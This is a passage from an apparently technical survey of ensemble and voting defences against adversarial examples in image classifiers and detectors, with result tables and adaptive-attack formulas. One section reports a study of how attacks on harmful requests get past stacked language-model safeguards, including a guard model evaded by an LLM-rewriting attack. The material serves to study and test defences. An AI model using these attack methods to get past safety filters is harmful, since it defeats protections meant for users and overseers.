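| FGSM | 99.8% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
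| BIM | 48.8% | 8.0% | 50% |
| DeepFool | 42.6% | 37.5% | 35% |
| C&W | 68.1% | 7.2% | 30% |

FGSM fails almost completely, but Bagnall and colleagues tuned the amount of training noise partly on how well the ensemble detected FGSM, which favoured that result.

They then attacked both parts of the loss at once, looking for images that the members would mislabel and also agree on. With the best balance they found, BIM reduced accuracy to 26.4%, and the validator caught only 27.1% of the images. Detection nearly halved, but more images also kept their correct labels, and the share accepted with a wrong label stayed at about half. The extra knowledge made the attack harder to detect but no more damaging, at least with BIM at this budget.

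In another test, a cruder attack did more harm. It used C&W on an ordinary network, without any knowledge of the ensemble but with a very large margin for the wrong label. The ensemble labelled 9.6% of the images correctly and detected 7.0%, so it must have accepted at least 83% with wrong labels. The changes to the images had an average L2 length of 3.3, which Bagnall and colleagues consider very high. BIM's changes on CIFAR-10 averaged 1.0.

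The mutated copies also had trouble with high-confidence adversarial examples, probably for a similar reason. Random noise almost never points in the direction of an attack, so ensemble members can learn to disagree on noisy inputs and still share the weakness that the attack exploits.

### Giving each network a different mistake

Sharif and colleagues train on attacks instead of noise, and decide in advance which wrong answer each network should give. The idea comes from n-version programming, a method from the 1970s and 1980s for making software reliable, in which several teams write the same program independently and all the versions run side by side. The versions should agree unless an input triggers a bug in one of them, so a mismatch is a warning. Earlier attempts to do this with neural networks varied the design or the training data, but failed because attacks that fooled one network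 also fooled the others.

n-ML works as follows:

1. Train a few ordinary reference networks.
2. Attack them with PGD. For every training image, make one adversarial example aimed at each wrong label, at each of four budgets.
3. For each network in the ensemble, draw a random reassignment of the labels in which no label stays where it was. One network's list might turn "bird" into "ship", and another's "bird" into "truck".
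4. Train each network to label clean images correctly and to give attacked images the reassigned label. If an example aims at "bird", the first network learns to call it "ship" and the second "truck".
5. Run all the networks on each new input and apply an agreement threshold to their labels.

The training loss adds the two aims together:

average loss on clean images with their true labels + λ × average loss on attacked images with their reassigned labels

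Sharif and colleagues found that λ = 2 worked best. They also chose the reassignments so that, in a group of up to nine networks for ten labels, no two networks reassign the same target to the same label. An attacker who aims at "bird" should then get a different answer from each network.

On CIFAR-10, the networks learned this almost perfectly against transferred attacks. They gave the attacker's label to less than 0.01% of examples from reference networks not used in the training, compared with 98.57% for ordinary networks, and gave the reassigned label to 99.99%. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 95.2% to 92.9%. The training worked less well on MNIST and the road signs, where the networks gave the reassigned label to about half of such examples, but the attacker's label to only 7% and 1%, respectively.

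Shared mistakes reduce false alarms on clean images. If five networks with 92.93% accuracy erred independently, all five would be right on 0.9293⁵ = 69.31% of the images. The real ensemble answered 84.82% correctly when all five had to agree. The networks share many of their mistakes on clean images, probably because some photographs are hard for all of them. A good validator therefore needs members that make the same mistakes on clean images but different ones on attacked images, and its designers should measure the correlation between mistakes separately for each.

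The next table gives results for attackers with increasing knowledge, at L∞ budgets of 8/255 for the colour images and 0.3 for MNIST. Clean accuracy counts a rejected image as an error.

| What the attacker has | Ensemble and data | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks only | 9 networks, CIFAR-10 | 94.50% | 0.00% |
| An n-ML ensemble with different reassignments | 9 networks, road signs | 98.30% | 1.56% |
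| The exact networks in use | 18 networks, road signs | 86.01% to 93.19% | up to 8.20% |
| The exact networks in use | 18 networks, MNIST | 95.22% | 1.30% |

A single adversarially trained network was 87.24% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the attack built on ordinary networks fooled it 14.02% of the time, so n-ML was clearly better on both measures. When the attacker had the exact networks, n-ML largely lost this advantage on two of the three datasets. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network was more accurate (99.25%) and a little easier to fool (3.70%). On CIFAR-10, neither defence was ahead on both measures. n-ML kept a clear lead on the road signs, and Sharif and colleagues attribute this to the 43 classes, which allow many reassignments.

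The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the test attacks closely resemble those in the training data. An attacker who follows the gradients of the deployed networks can find directions that the training never covered. Sharif and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD toward every wrong label, which is a fair test, but a longer or better search might find more attacks.

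The method fails when there are only two labels. The only possible reassignment swaps them, so every network in the ensemble would learn the same response. An adversarial example that makes a network misclassify A as B would be trained with the label A, which is correct, so the method would become a form of adversarial training. Three labels allow only two reassignments. The two-label limitation matters because many security systems use two labels, classifying files as malicious or harmless, or traffic as normal or hostile. Sharif and colleagues call it perhaps the most notable weakness of n-ML.

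Running the ensemble takes much less computation than running mutants. On CIFAR-10, 18 networks took 12 times as long as one, while the mutant validator needed at least 233 extra runs to accept an image.

### New networks for every image

An attacker with the exact networks can attack them all at once, so a defender might prefer to use new ones for each input. Doing this with mutants was too slow, taking about 23 minutes per image. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes using new networks each time practical for cameras on self-driving cars.

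AdROD works with object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and give each box an objectness score for how likely it is to contain something. The typical attack is a printed patch stuck on a stop sign so that the detector misses the sign. AdROD uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to turn random noise into a small correction to a standard detector's weights. Each new draw of noise gives a different detector, and producing one takes about a sixth as long as running it. The same noise also determines how to shuffle the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image, and the new detector expects images shuffled that way.

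Training uses only unaltered images and penalizes generated detectors whose weights are too similar. Wu and colleagues tested the two kinds of variety separately, using a patch designed to hide stop signs. In the versions with generated detectors, an object counts as found if any of ten detectors reports it. Accuracy is mean average precision on clean images, a score from 0 to 1 that drops when the system misses objects or reports ones that are not there.

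| Version | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One standard detector | 72.8% | 0.562 |
| Varied weights only | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Shuffled pixels only | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Both | 19.5% | 0.424 |

Varying the weights alone barely helps. Two networks with different weights can still respond to an adversarial patch in the same way, so the difference in their weights poorly predicts whether they will fail together. Giving each detector a differently scrambled version of the image changes how the patch appears in its input.

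Accuracy falls because ten detectors report more false objects than one. AdROD removes them by treating disagreement as evidence that an object is present, though in the label votes disagreement was a reason to reject the answer. A low-scoring box may be a false object or a real sign that the patch has nearly hidden. The patch fools only some detectors, so a real sign's objectness scores vary widely, whereas false objects tend to get similar scores from all of them. AdROD keeps a low-scoring box only if it is among the ten boxes whose scores vary most, and it also adds the standard detector's results. This restores accuracy to 0.541 and leaves attack success at 19.5%.

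Across ten kinds of patch on stop signs, people, traffic lights and cars, AdROD lowered attack success rates from 38–91% to 9–29%. In a third party's test on a moving vehicle, it lowered one patch's success rate from 76% to 31%. Checking every frame with ten detectors takes 13 times as long as using one, and a small onboard computer can process only 5.4 frames a second this way. A second mode therefore runs all ten only when an object the car has been tracking suddenly disappears.

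Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows everything except the random noise and designs the patch against sample detectors from the same hypernetwork. The best of these attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time, up from 19.5%. Designing the patch to reduce disagreement between the detectors made the attack less successful.

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. When the attacker used ten sample detectors instead of two, the patch's success rate fell to between 22% and 33% even on the undefended detector. This suggests that the attack failed as much because its search for a patch was weak as because the defence was strong. An attacker with more computing time might find a patch that works on most of the detectors the hypernetwork can produce.

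### Votes among detectors

In all the label votes so far, every member classifies the input. Another group of systems keeps a single classifier and adds several detectors that judge whether the input is an attack. Their votes work differently from label votes because the rule for combining them determines which kind of error becomes less common.

Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of bad inputs and wrongly reject 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent. Rejecting an input when either detector flags it catches 99% of bad inputs but also rejects 9.75% of good ones. Rejecting it only when both flag it catches 81% of bad inputs and rejects 0.25% of good ones.

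*Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) adds up weighted scores instead of using either rule. It uses three detectors that measure how unusual the input looks in the hidden layers of one network. One measures the input's distance from the average of the training images, another measures how its nearest neighbours are spaced, and the third checks whether it falls outside a boundary drawn around normal images. Logistic regression, a standard method for fitting weights to examples, turns the scores into one probability that the image is adversarial.

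The detectors caught partly different sets of attacked images, so combining them helped. Across two network designs, three datasets and four attacks, the combination matched or beat every single detector in 22 of 24 settings. The gains were largest on DeepFool and C&W, the hardest attacks. On one network, AUROC for DeepFool images from CIFAR-10 rose from 0.852 with the best single detector to 0.894 with the combination.

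Those weights came from examples of the same attack that the test used. When Craighero and colleagues fitted everything on FGSM and tested on the other three attacks, the combination had the highest AUROC in only 7 of 18 settings. In the worst case, two of the detectors scored 0.981 and 0.958 alone, the third scored 0.315, and the combination scored 0.603. The third detector had been useful against FGSM, so the combination presumably relied on it, but it tended to rank images from the new attack as less suspicious than clean images. A plain two-out-of-three vote might have limited the damage. Craighero and colleagues did not test attacks that target the detectors, though they expect detectors this varied to be hard to fool all at once.

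*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) combines averaging with a requirement that two tests agree. It checks inputs to CLIP, a model that recognises images by matching them to written descriptions. Three small networks score each image using CLIP's internal features. VoteAlign puts the scores on a common scale and averages them, then raises an alarm only if the average exceeds a threshold and a separate linear classifier also labels the image an attack. The linear classifier can cancel false alarms, whereas raising the threshold to prevent them would let more attacks through. The classifier can also cancel correct alarms, but it rarely did. VoteAlign detected 99.97% of successful PGD attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. The best competing method detected 95.56% and raised 89.

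VoteAlign's false alarm rate is 0.027%, so if one input in a thousand is a successful attack, about 79% of its alarms would be real, compared with about 0.35% for the mutants on CIFAR-10. However, the attacks targeted only CLIP's label and had a small budget of 3/255, and the detector had trained on PGD attacks too. All four parts of the detector use the same internal features, so an attacker who learned to make those features look normal could evade all four at once. VoteAlign learns to separate attacked images from normal ones, so its training doesn't teach it to reject an ordinary photograph that CLIP gets wrong.

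Companies that run language models often use the either-detector rule, placing several safeguards around a model so that any one of them can stop a harmful exchange. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether the safeguards fail independently. They used 100 harmful requests, two small language models from 2023 and seven safeguards, including a filter for improbable text, a separate guard model that classifies requests and replies, and two classifiers that use the model's internal activations. Their main results are for Vicuna, the less likely of the two models to refuse.

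They separate three questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the same requests get through when an attacker tailors the wording to each safeguard in turn. Excluding the guard model, the correlation between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the association. A correlation between two defences is therefore little evidence of a shared weakness without a no-defence baseline for comparison.

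Two safeguards may also fail on the same prompt. One pair's failures had a correlation of 1 here, but only because neither safeguard blocked any of the 800 test prompts.

A company cares most about how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds. The table shows attack success for the six safeguards other than the guard model.

| Estimate for six safeguards together | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Multiplying their separate rates, as if independent | 14% |
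| Counting the requests that got past every safeguard separately | 47% |
| Attacking the assembled stack | 57% |
| Strongest of the six alone | 65% |

Six safeguards were better than one, but by much less than either calculation predicted. Four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested were no better than the stronger safeguard in each pair. The full stack of seven refused 83% of a matched set of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the model alone. Adding up the refusals of the separate safeguards predicted 60%. The rest came from safeguards affecting one another, since some change the prompt that the next one receives.

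The guard model provided nearly all the protection, holding attack success to 3% by itself. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, the attack got past the guard 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts.

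## Voting among robust models

Most of the label votes so far used members that an attacker could easily fool individually, and relied on those members failing in different ways. If adversarial training makes every member resist most small changes to an image, the attacker has few changes left to choose from and must find one that fools a majority of the members.

### Fooling two models at one point

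Take one image x and three models. Let Aᵢ be the set of perturbations within the budget that make model i mislabel the image. An attacker can fool model i alone if Aᵢ contains any perturbation at all. To take away the correct majority, the attacker needs a perturbation that lies in at least two of the sets:

(A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (A₁ ∩ A₃) ∪ (A₂ ∩ A₃)

Suppose an attacker can change only two numbers, by amounts a and b, each from −1 to 1. Model 1 is wrong when a is above 0.8, model 2 when a is below −0.8, and model 3 when b is above 0.8. Models 1 and 2 never fail together, but setting both a and b to 0.9 fools models 1 and 3, so the vote fails too. If model 3 were wrong only when b is above 0.8 and a is between −0.5 and 0.5, no permitted change would fool two models at once. The vote would then always be right, even though the attacker could still fool any single model.

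In the version where the vote fails, only 2% of the permitted perturbations defeat it. That would be reassuring if the perturbations were random, which is when independent errors help. But an attacker needs only one that works, so the vote's security depends on whether the sets of perturbations that fool each model overlap at all. Ordinary networks have so many weaknesses that these sets almost always overlap, which is why attacks on ensembles of non-robust models work so well.

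The linear case gives an idea of how much a second model can help. Suppose an image lies at an L2 distance d from the boundaries of two linear classifiers, and the shortest routes to the two boundaries form an angle θ. The cheapest way to cross both is to go between the two routes. A step of length t in that direction covers t · cos(θ/2) of the distance to each boundary, so fooling both models takes a change of length

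d / cos(θ/2) = d × √(2 / (1 + cos θ))

The second model adds nothing if the routes to fooling the two models coincide. If the routes are at right angles, the attacker needs a 41% larger change to fool both. This gain is useful, but an attacker who can make slightly larger changes cancels it.

### Adding scores or counting labels

Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, tested whether robust networks that other researchers had designed could resist attacks better when combined. They began with three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10: the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, TRADES and MART. TRADES adds a penalty when a network's output on an attacked image differs from its output on the clean one, and MART adapts TRADES to give more weight to images that the network misclassifies.

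Under AutoAttack, the individual networks had robust accuracies of 46.94% (PGD), 54.08% (TRADES) and 54.86% (MART). Summing their logits gave 51.9%, worse than TRADES or MART alone. On the images the attacker made to fool the sum, TRADES was still right 65.5% of the time and MART 66.8%, but the PGD-trained network only 48.8%. The attacker had mostly fooled the weakest network, whose wrong logits were large enough to outweigh those of the other two.

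A hard vote prevents this, because a fooled member has only one vote, however large its scores are. Hard voting with the same three networks had a robust accuracy of 57.32%.

The gain is modest. If every network were wrong wherever a stronger one was, the majority vote would be exactly as robust as the middle network, at 54.08%. It is about three points more robust because the networks fail at different perturbations.

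A hard vote isn't always the better choice, as the other combinations that Devvrit and colleagues tested show.

| Members | Logits added | Labels counted |
|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES networks | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| PGD, TRADES and MART | 51.9% | 57.32% |
| Best trio from five similarly robust kinds | 57.9% | 59.17% |

With three networks of the same kind, adding the logits worked better, probably because no member was weak enough to spoil the total and the sum kept information about how sure each one was. With different kinds of similar strength, counting labels was ahead by a little over one point. The large advantage appeared only when one member was much weaker than the others. (Each column uses the attack suited to that type of vote, so differences of a point are uncertain.)

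These ensembles always answer, and choose one member's label at random if all three disagree. A validator would reject such an image. The ensembles' robust accuracy is 57.32%, but a validator would accept wrong labels on fewer than the other 42.68% of images, because some of those would have no majority. The published results don't separate them from the images on which two members agreed on the same wrong label.

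### Measuring how differently the members fail

Devvrit and colleagues wanted a way to check whether different training methods really produce different weaknesses. They attacked two networks separately on the same image and measured the angle θ between the two perturbations. A cosine of 1 means that both attacks changed the image in the same direction, and a cosine near 0 means that the directions had almost nothing in common. These are the averages for PGD attacks on separately trained pairs:

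| | TRADES | MART | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| MART | 0.365 | 0.477 | 0.203 |
| PGD-trained | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

If an attack moves every pixel value by the full budget, the cosine shows how often the two perturbations move a value the same way. A cosine of 0.485 means that they agree on 74% of the values, and 0.2 means 60%. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 values usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so perturbations with a cosine of 0.2 are still clearly related. Under the linear formula, an attacker would need a change 16% larger than for one model at a cosine of 0.485, and 29% larger at 0.2. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the experiments limited the change in L∞ and the networks aren't linear, but they help explain why the gains were a few points rather than tens of points.

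The authors conclude that different loss functions lead to more varied decision boundaries. The table mostly supports this, but two PGD-trained networks differ from each other almost as much as either differs from a TRADES network. The low cosines of PGD-trained networks may therefore come more from PGD training itself than from differences between methods. The vote results fit this reading. Under the first set of attacks, voting among three PGD-trained networks improved robustness by about five points over a single one, compared with about three points for three TRADES or three MART networks.

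A less robust network can improve the vote if its errors differ enough from the others'. Replacing one of three TRADES networks with a PGD-trained one raised robust accuracy from 54.9% to 56.03%, although the PGD-trained network was seven points weaker on its own.

### Attacking a hard vote

A hard vote is awkward to attack because counting labels produces no gradient. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the count as it was, so the attacker gets no hint about which direction to take. Earlier testers had attacked the sum of the members' logits as a substitute. Devvrit and colleagues added three methods that work with existing attacks:

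- Attack the weakest correct member. At each step, find the members that still give the right label, pick the one that gives it the lowest probability, and take a small step against that member. Then check the vote again, and repeat until the majority is wrong or the steps run out.
- Add up the attack losses of all the members and raise or lower the total, as the attack requires.
- Attack only as many members as it takes to defeat the majority. With three members, try each of the three pairs.

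Attacking the weakest correct member was the most effective approach. This attack skips networks that are already wrong and switches targets as the image changes. The next table shows the robust accuracy of two hard votes under six attacks, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The Brendel and Bethge attack (B&B) is a white-box attack like FAB, while RayS uses only the final labels.

| Attack | Three TRADES | PGD, TRADES and MART |
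|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the summed logits | 58.85% | 65.22% |
| RayS | 62.60% | 62.57% |
| C&W on each pair | 58.28% | 60.59% |
| FAB on the weakest correct member | 56.62% | 59.03% |
| B&B on the weakest correct member | 56.90% | 58.68% |
| AutoAttack on the weakest correct member | 54.90% | 57.32% |

A tester who attacked only the summed logits would have overestimated the mixed vote's robustness by almost eight points, for the same reason that adding scores was a poor defence. The attack can give a wrong class the highest total by fooling only the PGD-trained network. That meets the attack's objective, even though two other members still outvote that network.

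RayS did worse than the best gradient-based attacks on both votes. This is a good sign, because some defences only appear robust by making their gradients useless, and an attack that needs no gradients would do better against them.

The reported figures are still upper bounds. For each ensemble, the team used the accuracy under the single most effective attack, rather than counting an image as an error if any of the six attacks succeeded. Attacking the weakest member is also greedy. A step that fools one member may undo the attack on another, and a search that optimized against both together might succeed where this one failed. The attacks also used a budget of 0.03, slightly below the 8/255 (about 0.0314) stated in the paper.

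### Choosing members from a larger pool

With seven networks there are 35 possible trios, and attacking all of them thoroughly is expensive. Devvrit and colleagues devised a cheaper way to compare them:

1. Take about 4,500 images and divide them equally among the seven networks.
2. Attack each image using only the network assigned to it.
3. For every trio, count the attacked images that at least two members label correctly.
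4. Choose the trio with the highest count.

This takes 4,500 attacks instead of 157,500. It rewards trios whose members are robust themselves and also resist examples that transfer from other networks.

To check the method, the team attacked all 35 trios directly. Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, was 0.53 between the predicted and measured rankings. If there are no ties, the method puts about three out of four pairs of trios in the right order. The best trio was among the method's top three choices in each of three runs, so the method works better for making a shortlist than as a final test. The method's images target one network at a time, whereas a capable attacker would target two.

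The winning trio combined the PGD-trained network with TRADES-AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training, and PGD+HE, which changes how the network represents images internally. The trio's robust accuracy was 59.84%, compared with 57.6% for TRADES-AWP alone. It includes the least robust of the seven networks, so picking the three networks with the best individual scores would have missed it. But the exact choice matters little, since the runner-up was only 0.06 points behind.

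TRADES-AWP was well ahead of the rest of the pool, which limited how much voting could help. Without it, the best trio reached 59.2%, over four points more than the strongest remaining network. Voting helps most when several members are about equally robust.

That was a leading result in 2020. The best published network trained only on CIFAR-10 images had a robust accuracy of 56.17%, and those above 59% all used extra data. By July 2026, the best single network in Bunzel's survey reached 75.28%, about 15 points above the winning vote. Better training of single networks has therefore raised robust accuracy much more than voting did in these experiments. A vote among today's networks might still add a few points, but the 2020 results suggest that it would need at least two other networks nearly as robust as the best one, with different enough weaknesses.

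### Recovering accuracy on clean images

A validator also has to accept good inputs, and adversarial training makes networks less accurate on those. Saligrama and Leclerc (2020), in *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context*, used an ensemble to recover some of that accuracy. A network trained against smaller perturbations stays more accurate on clean images but is easier to fool. They hoped that combining several such networks would make up for the lost robustness.

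They trained eight CIFAR-10 networks at an L2 budget of 0.22 and attacked them at 0.5. The ensemble used a soft vote, adding up the members' probabilities.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 94.6% | 0.4% |
| One network trained at 0.5 | 88.3% | 68.7% |
| Eight networks trained at 0.22 | 94.0% | 68.8% |

The strongly robust network lost 6.3 points of clean accuracy, while the ensemble lost only 0.6 and was just as robust in this test. In a validator, the smaller loss could mean fewer good images on which the members are wrong or disagree.

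Saligrama and Leclerc explain the benefit as a game in which the defender picks one of several networks at random and the attacker must choose a perturbation without knowing which. Since the defender could always pick the best network, the best random mixture does at least as well on average. This argument covers a random choice with well-chosen probabilities, but doesn't guarantee the same for summing the networks' output probabilities. They also suggest that two networks may need different perturbations to make the same mistake.

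The attack was PGD with only seven steps, which is far weaker than AutoAttack, and a stronger attack might hurt the mildly robust networks more than the strongly robust one. They also don't report results for one network trained at 0.22 on its own, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from combining eight networks and how much from the milder training.

They did separate the two effects for networks trained at 0.5. Going from one network to two raised accuracy under attack from 68.73% to 71.19%, and eight reached 73.08%. Sixteen added only another 0.29 points. Clean accuracy rose by about one point at most. Adding more networks of the same kind soon brings little benefit, much as it does with ordinary errors.

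Another method, which used fewer networks, joined the features of a strongly trained network to those of a weakly trained one. Its accuracy was 91.4% on clean images and 68.0% under attack, so it recovered about half of the lost clean accuracy.

### Training the members together

The members of the ensembles above trained independently. In two later methods, what each member learns depends on the combined results of all the members.

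Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, improve an existing ensemble with a method called iGAT. They attack the ensemble's combined output, then train one member on each attacked image. They choose the member at random, but favour the one that gives the correct label the highest probability. With eight members, that member gets the image about half the time, the next most confident in the correct label gets it a quarter of the time, and so on. When the ensemble is wrong, an extra penalty discourages members from giving very high scores.

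Assigning hard images to the member that already performs best on them worked best. In tests with PGD, this gave a robust accuracy of 46.25%, compared with 42.60% for random assignment and 41.31% for favouring the worst member. The method suits an ensemble that averages probabilities, because one specialist that gives the right label a very high probability can outweigh several members whose probabilities are spread across labels. It would probably suit a hard vote less well, since a specialist would have only one vote.

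Deng and Mu also compared averaging with a rule that takes, for each label, the highest probability any member assigns it. Averaging was usually more robust, often by a wide margin. For GAL, an earlier ensemble, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.76% with averaging and 9.26% with the highest-probability rule. An attacker can defeat the highest-probability rule if just one member assigns a very high probability to a wrong label.

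Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, concentrate on images where a member's contribution could decide the result. If two of three members disagree about an image, the third settles it. Their method, CEAT, therefore makes the third member train harder on such images. Part of its loss measures how much the member's output changes when someone attacks the image, and CEAT multiplies that part by

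exp(μ × |h_b − h_c|)

where h_b and h_c are the probabilities that the other two members give the correct label. With μ = 5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 multiply this part of the loss by 55, while 0.9 and 0.8 multiply it by only 1.6. A similar term for clean images protects ordinary accuracy.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results with averaged outputs. ADP is an older method that encourages members to give different scores to the wrong labels, and FASTEN was the most robust earlier method in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

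| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 82.14% | 35.53% |
| ADP with iGAT | 84.96% | 40.36% |
| FASTEN | 81.21% | 47.71% |
| CEAT, set to favour robustness | 85.74% | 51.75% |
| CEAT, set to favour clean accuracy | 89.14% | 46.74% |

iGAT's gain on ADP is its largest under AutoAttack. On the three other CIFAR-10 ensembles that the team improved, the gain was between 0.1 and 1.8 points. The headline improvement of "up to 17%" is relative, and refers to a rise from 39.63% to 46.27% under PGD.

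All these figures are below the 54.86% of the single MART network from 2020. The comparison isn't fair, because the ensembles' members may be much smaller. Deng and Mu, for example, used eight copies of ResNet-20, a very small design. But both papers mainly compare their ensembles with other ensembles. These comparisons show that joint training improves an ensemble, but they don't show whether one larger robust network would be a better use of the same computing time.

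### When the weakest member sets the limit

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied language models that answer questions about images. Such a model relies on a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into features the language model can use. They connected two encoders to one language model and found that the combination was about as robust as the weaker encoder, which seems to conflict with the hard-vote results.

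The scores in the table measure how closely descriptions of photographs match ones that people wrote, and can exceed 100. CLIP is an ordinary encoder, FARE is a version of CLIP with some adversarial training, and the two AdvXL encoders had adversarial training on a much larger scale.

| Encoders | Clean images | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.49 | 12.35 |
| FARE | 117.94 | 61.07 |
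| AdvXL-G | 110.40 | 93.21 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.94 | 18.07 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.79 | 64.76 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.89 | 94.44 |

Adding CLIP to the robust encoder improved descriptions of clean images by about 15 points but removed most of the robustness. Two robust encoders together did slightly better than either alone, but not under a stronger attack at the same budget, where AdvXL-G scored 76.59 alone and 74.97 with AdvXL-H.

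The encoders pass their features to the language model instead of voting. The model has learned to rely on both sets, so an attacker can mislead it by corrupting one badly enough. This is close to what happened when Devvrit and colleagues added logits and the PGD-trained network worsened the total. Neither method limits a fooled member's influence the way a hard vote does, which is why the same network could be harmful in a sum and useful in a vote.

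This protection is limited. If one of three voters has no robustness at all, an attacker can fool it at almost any perturbed point and then needs to fool only one of the other two. The vote would be no more robust than the weaker of those two, and probably less. Although a member with a robust accuracy of 47% can help a hard vote, an ordinary network with a robust accuracy near zero will almost certainly hurt it.

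A validator can also reject an image. If it accepts one only when all the members agree on the label, an attacker who wants it to accept a wrong label must fool every member, including the most robust.

| How the system combines its members | What an attacker needs for a wrong answer | Member that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Merged features or summed logits | Push one member far enough | The weakest |
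| Majority of three | Fool two at the same point | The middle one |
| Unanimous agreement | Fool all at the same point, with the same label | The strongest |

Unanimity has a price, since an attacker who only wants to block good inputs can do so by fooling the weakest member.

### Pairing a standard network with a robust one

An ensemble needs at least two models to reject an input by disagreement. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues) proposed a detector that compares the decisions of two models. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) calls detection based on disagreement among several models "prediction inconsistency".

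Han, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, have a simple version. A primary network f labels the image, and an auxiliary network g checks the label. If f chooses label y, the suspicion score is

1 − g_y(x)

where g_y(x) is the probability that g gives to y. If f says "cat" and g gives "cat" a probability of 0.03, the score is 0.97 and the validator rejects the image. An engineer can set the threshold using only normal images, for example so that 5% of them fail.

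The method uses f's label but ignores its probabilities. This matters when f is robust, because robust networks tend to be less confident. On CIFAR-10, with a robust f, comparing the full lists of probabilities from both networks gave an average AUROC of 0.789, while the simple score gave 0.993.

The team tried several auxiliary networks. One was a robust convolutional network, which slides filters across an image. Another was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches and had only ordinary training. The table gives the average AUROC over ten attack settings aimed at the primary network.

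| Auxiliary network | Standard f, CIFAR-10 | Robust f, CIFAR-10 | Standard f, ImageNet | Robust f, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust convolutional network | 0.951 | 0.928 | 0.969 | 0.951 |
| Standard vision transformer | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.968 |

A robust checker works well alongside a standard network, but the standard transformer works better. Han and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's very different design and its high accuracy on clean images. It labelled 98.35% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 83.44% for the robust checker, so it flagged fewer correct labels.

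The transformer was also far more accurate than the networks it was checking. The standard primary network was 92.21% accurate and the robust one 74.19%, so an engineer might reasonably ask why the transformer isn't labelling the images itself. The tests also started from images that the primary network labelled correctly, so they don't measure how well the pair catches natural mistakes.

So far the attacker was unaware of the checker. Han and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of both networks, and used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to push both towards the same wrong label t:

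minimise L(f(x + δ), t) + λ · L(g(x + δ), t)

They set λ to 1, which gives both networks equal weight. The standard transformer was the checker throughout.

| Primary network | AUROC, attack on f only | AUROC, attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 0.985 | 0.581 |
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.872 |
| Standard, ImageNet | 0.985 | 0.793 |
| Robust, ImageNet | 0.962 | 0.860 |

On CIFAR-10, two standard networks together were little better than guessing once the attacker targeted both. Replacing one with a robust network preserved much of the detection. This would be expected under the unanimity rule, because the same small perturbation must also change the robust network's prediction, which leaves less room to make the transformer confident of the same wrong label.

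At an AUROC of 0.872, the scores of attacked and normal images still overlap considerably, so a threshold with few false alarms could miss many attacks. The team tried only one value of λ and one type of search, and an attack that balances the two losses better might lower the figures further. Even so, the results suggest that combining the two networks is practical. An accurate standard network can keep false alarms low and catch attacks made without knowledge of it, while a robust one makes it harder for an informed attacker to get both to agree.

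## What an attacker who knows about the vote can do

A vote catches an attacked image when the image fools one network but too few of the others. An attacker who knows about the vote instead looks for an image to which enough of the networks give the same wrong label. Researchers have usually found such images, mostly with well-known methods. The defences differ in how much more the attacker has to change the image, and in how thoroughly their inventors tried to defeat them.

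### Building the attack

Since counting labels gives no gradient, the attacker needs a smooth stand-in for the count. The margin loss from the C&W attack works well. If zᵢ(j) is the logit that member i gives to label j, and t is the wrong label the attacker wants, the loss for that member on an altered image x′ is

ℓᵢ(x′) = max( [max over j ≠ t of zᵢ(j)] − zᵢ(t), −κ )

With κ = 0, this is positive while the member prefers another label and zero once t is ahead. The attacker then looks for the image that minimises

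‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σᵢ ℓᵢ(x′)

where c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. The sum reaches zero only when every member gives t. Making a fooled member even more confident doesn't lower it further, so the search concentrates on the members that still resist.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. Many published tests used inconsistent losses, so even a perfect search could have missed a successful attack.

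Some systems need additional techniques:

- If the system uses random noise or random copies, the attacker computes the gradient for many random draws and averages the results. This is called expectation over transformation.
- If a step has no useful gradient, such as rounding colours, the attacker runs the real step when computing the output but substitutes a similar smooth function when computing the gradient.
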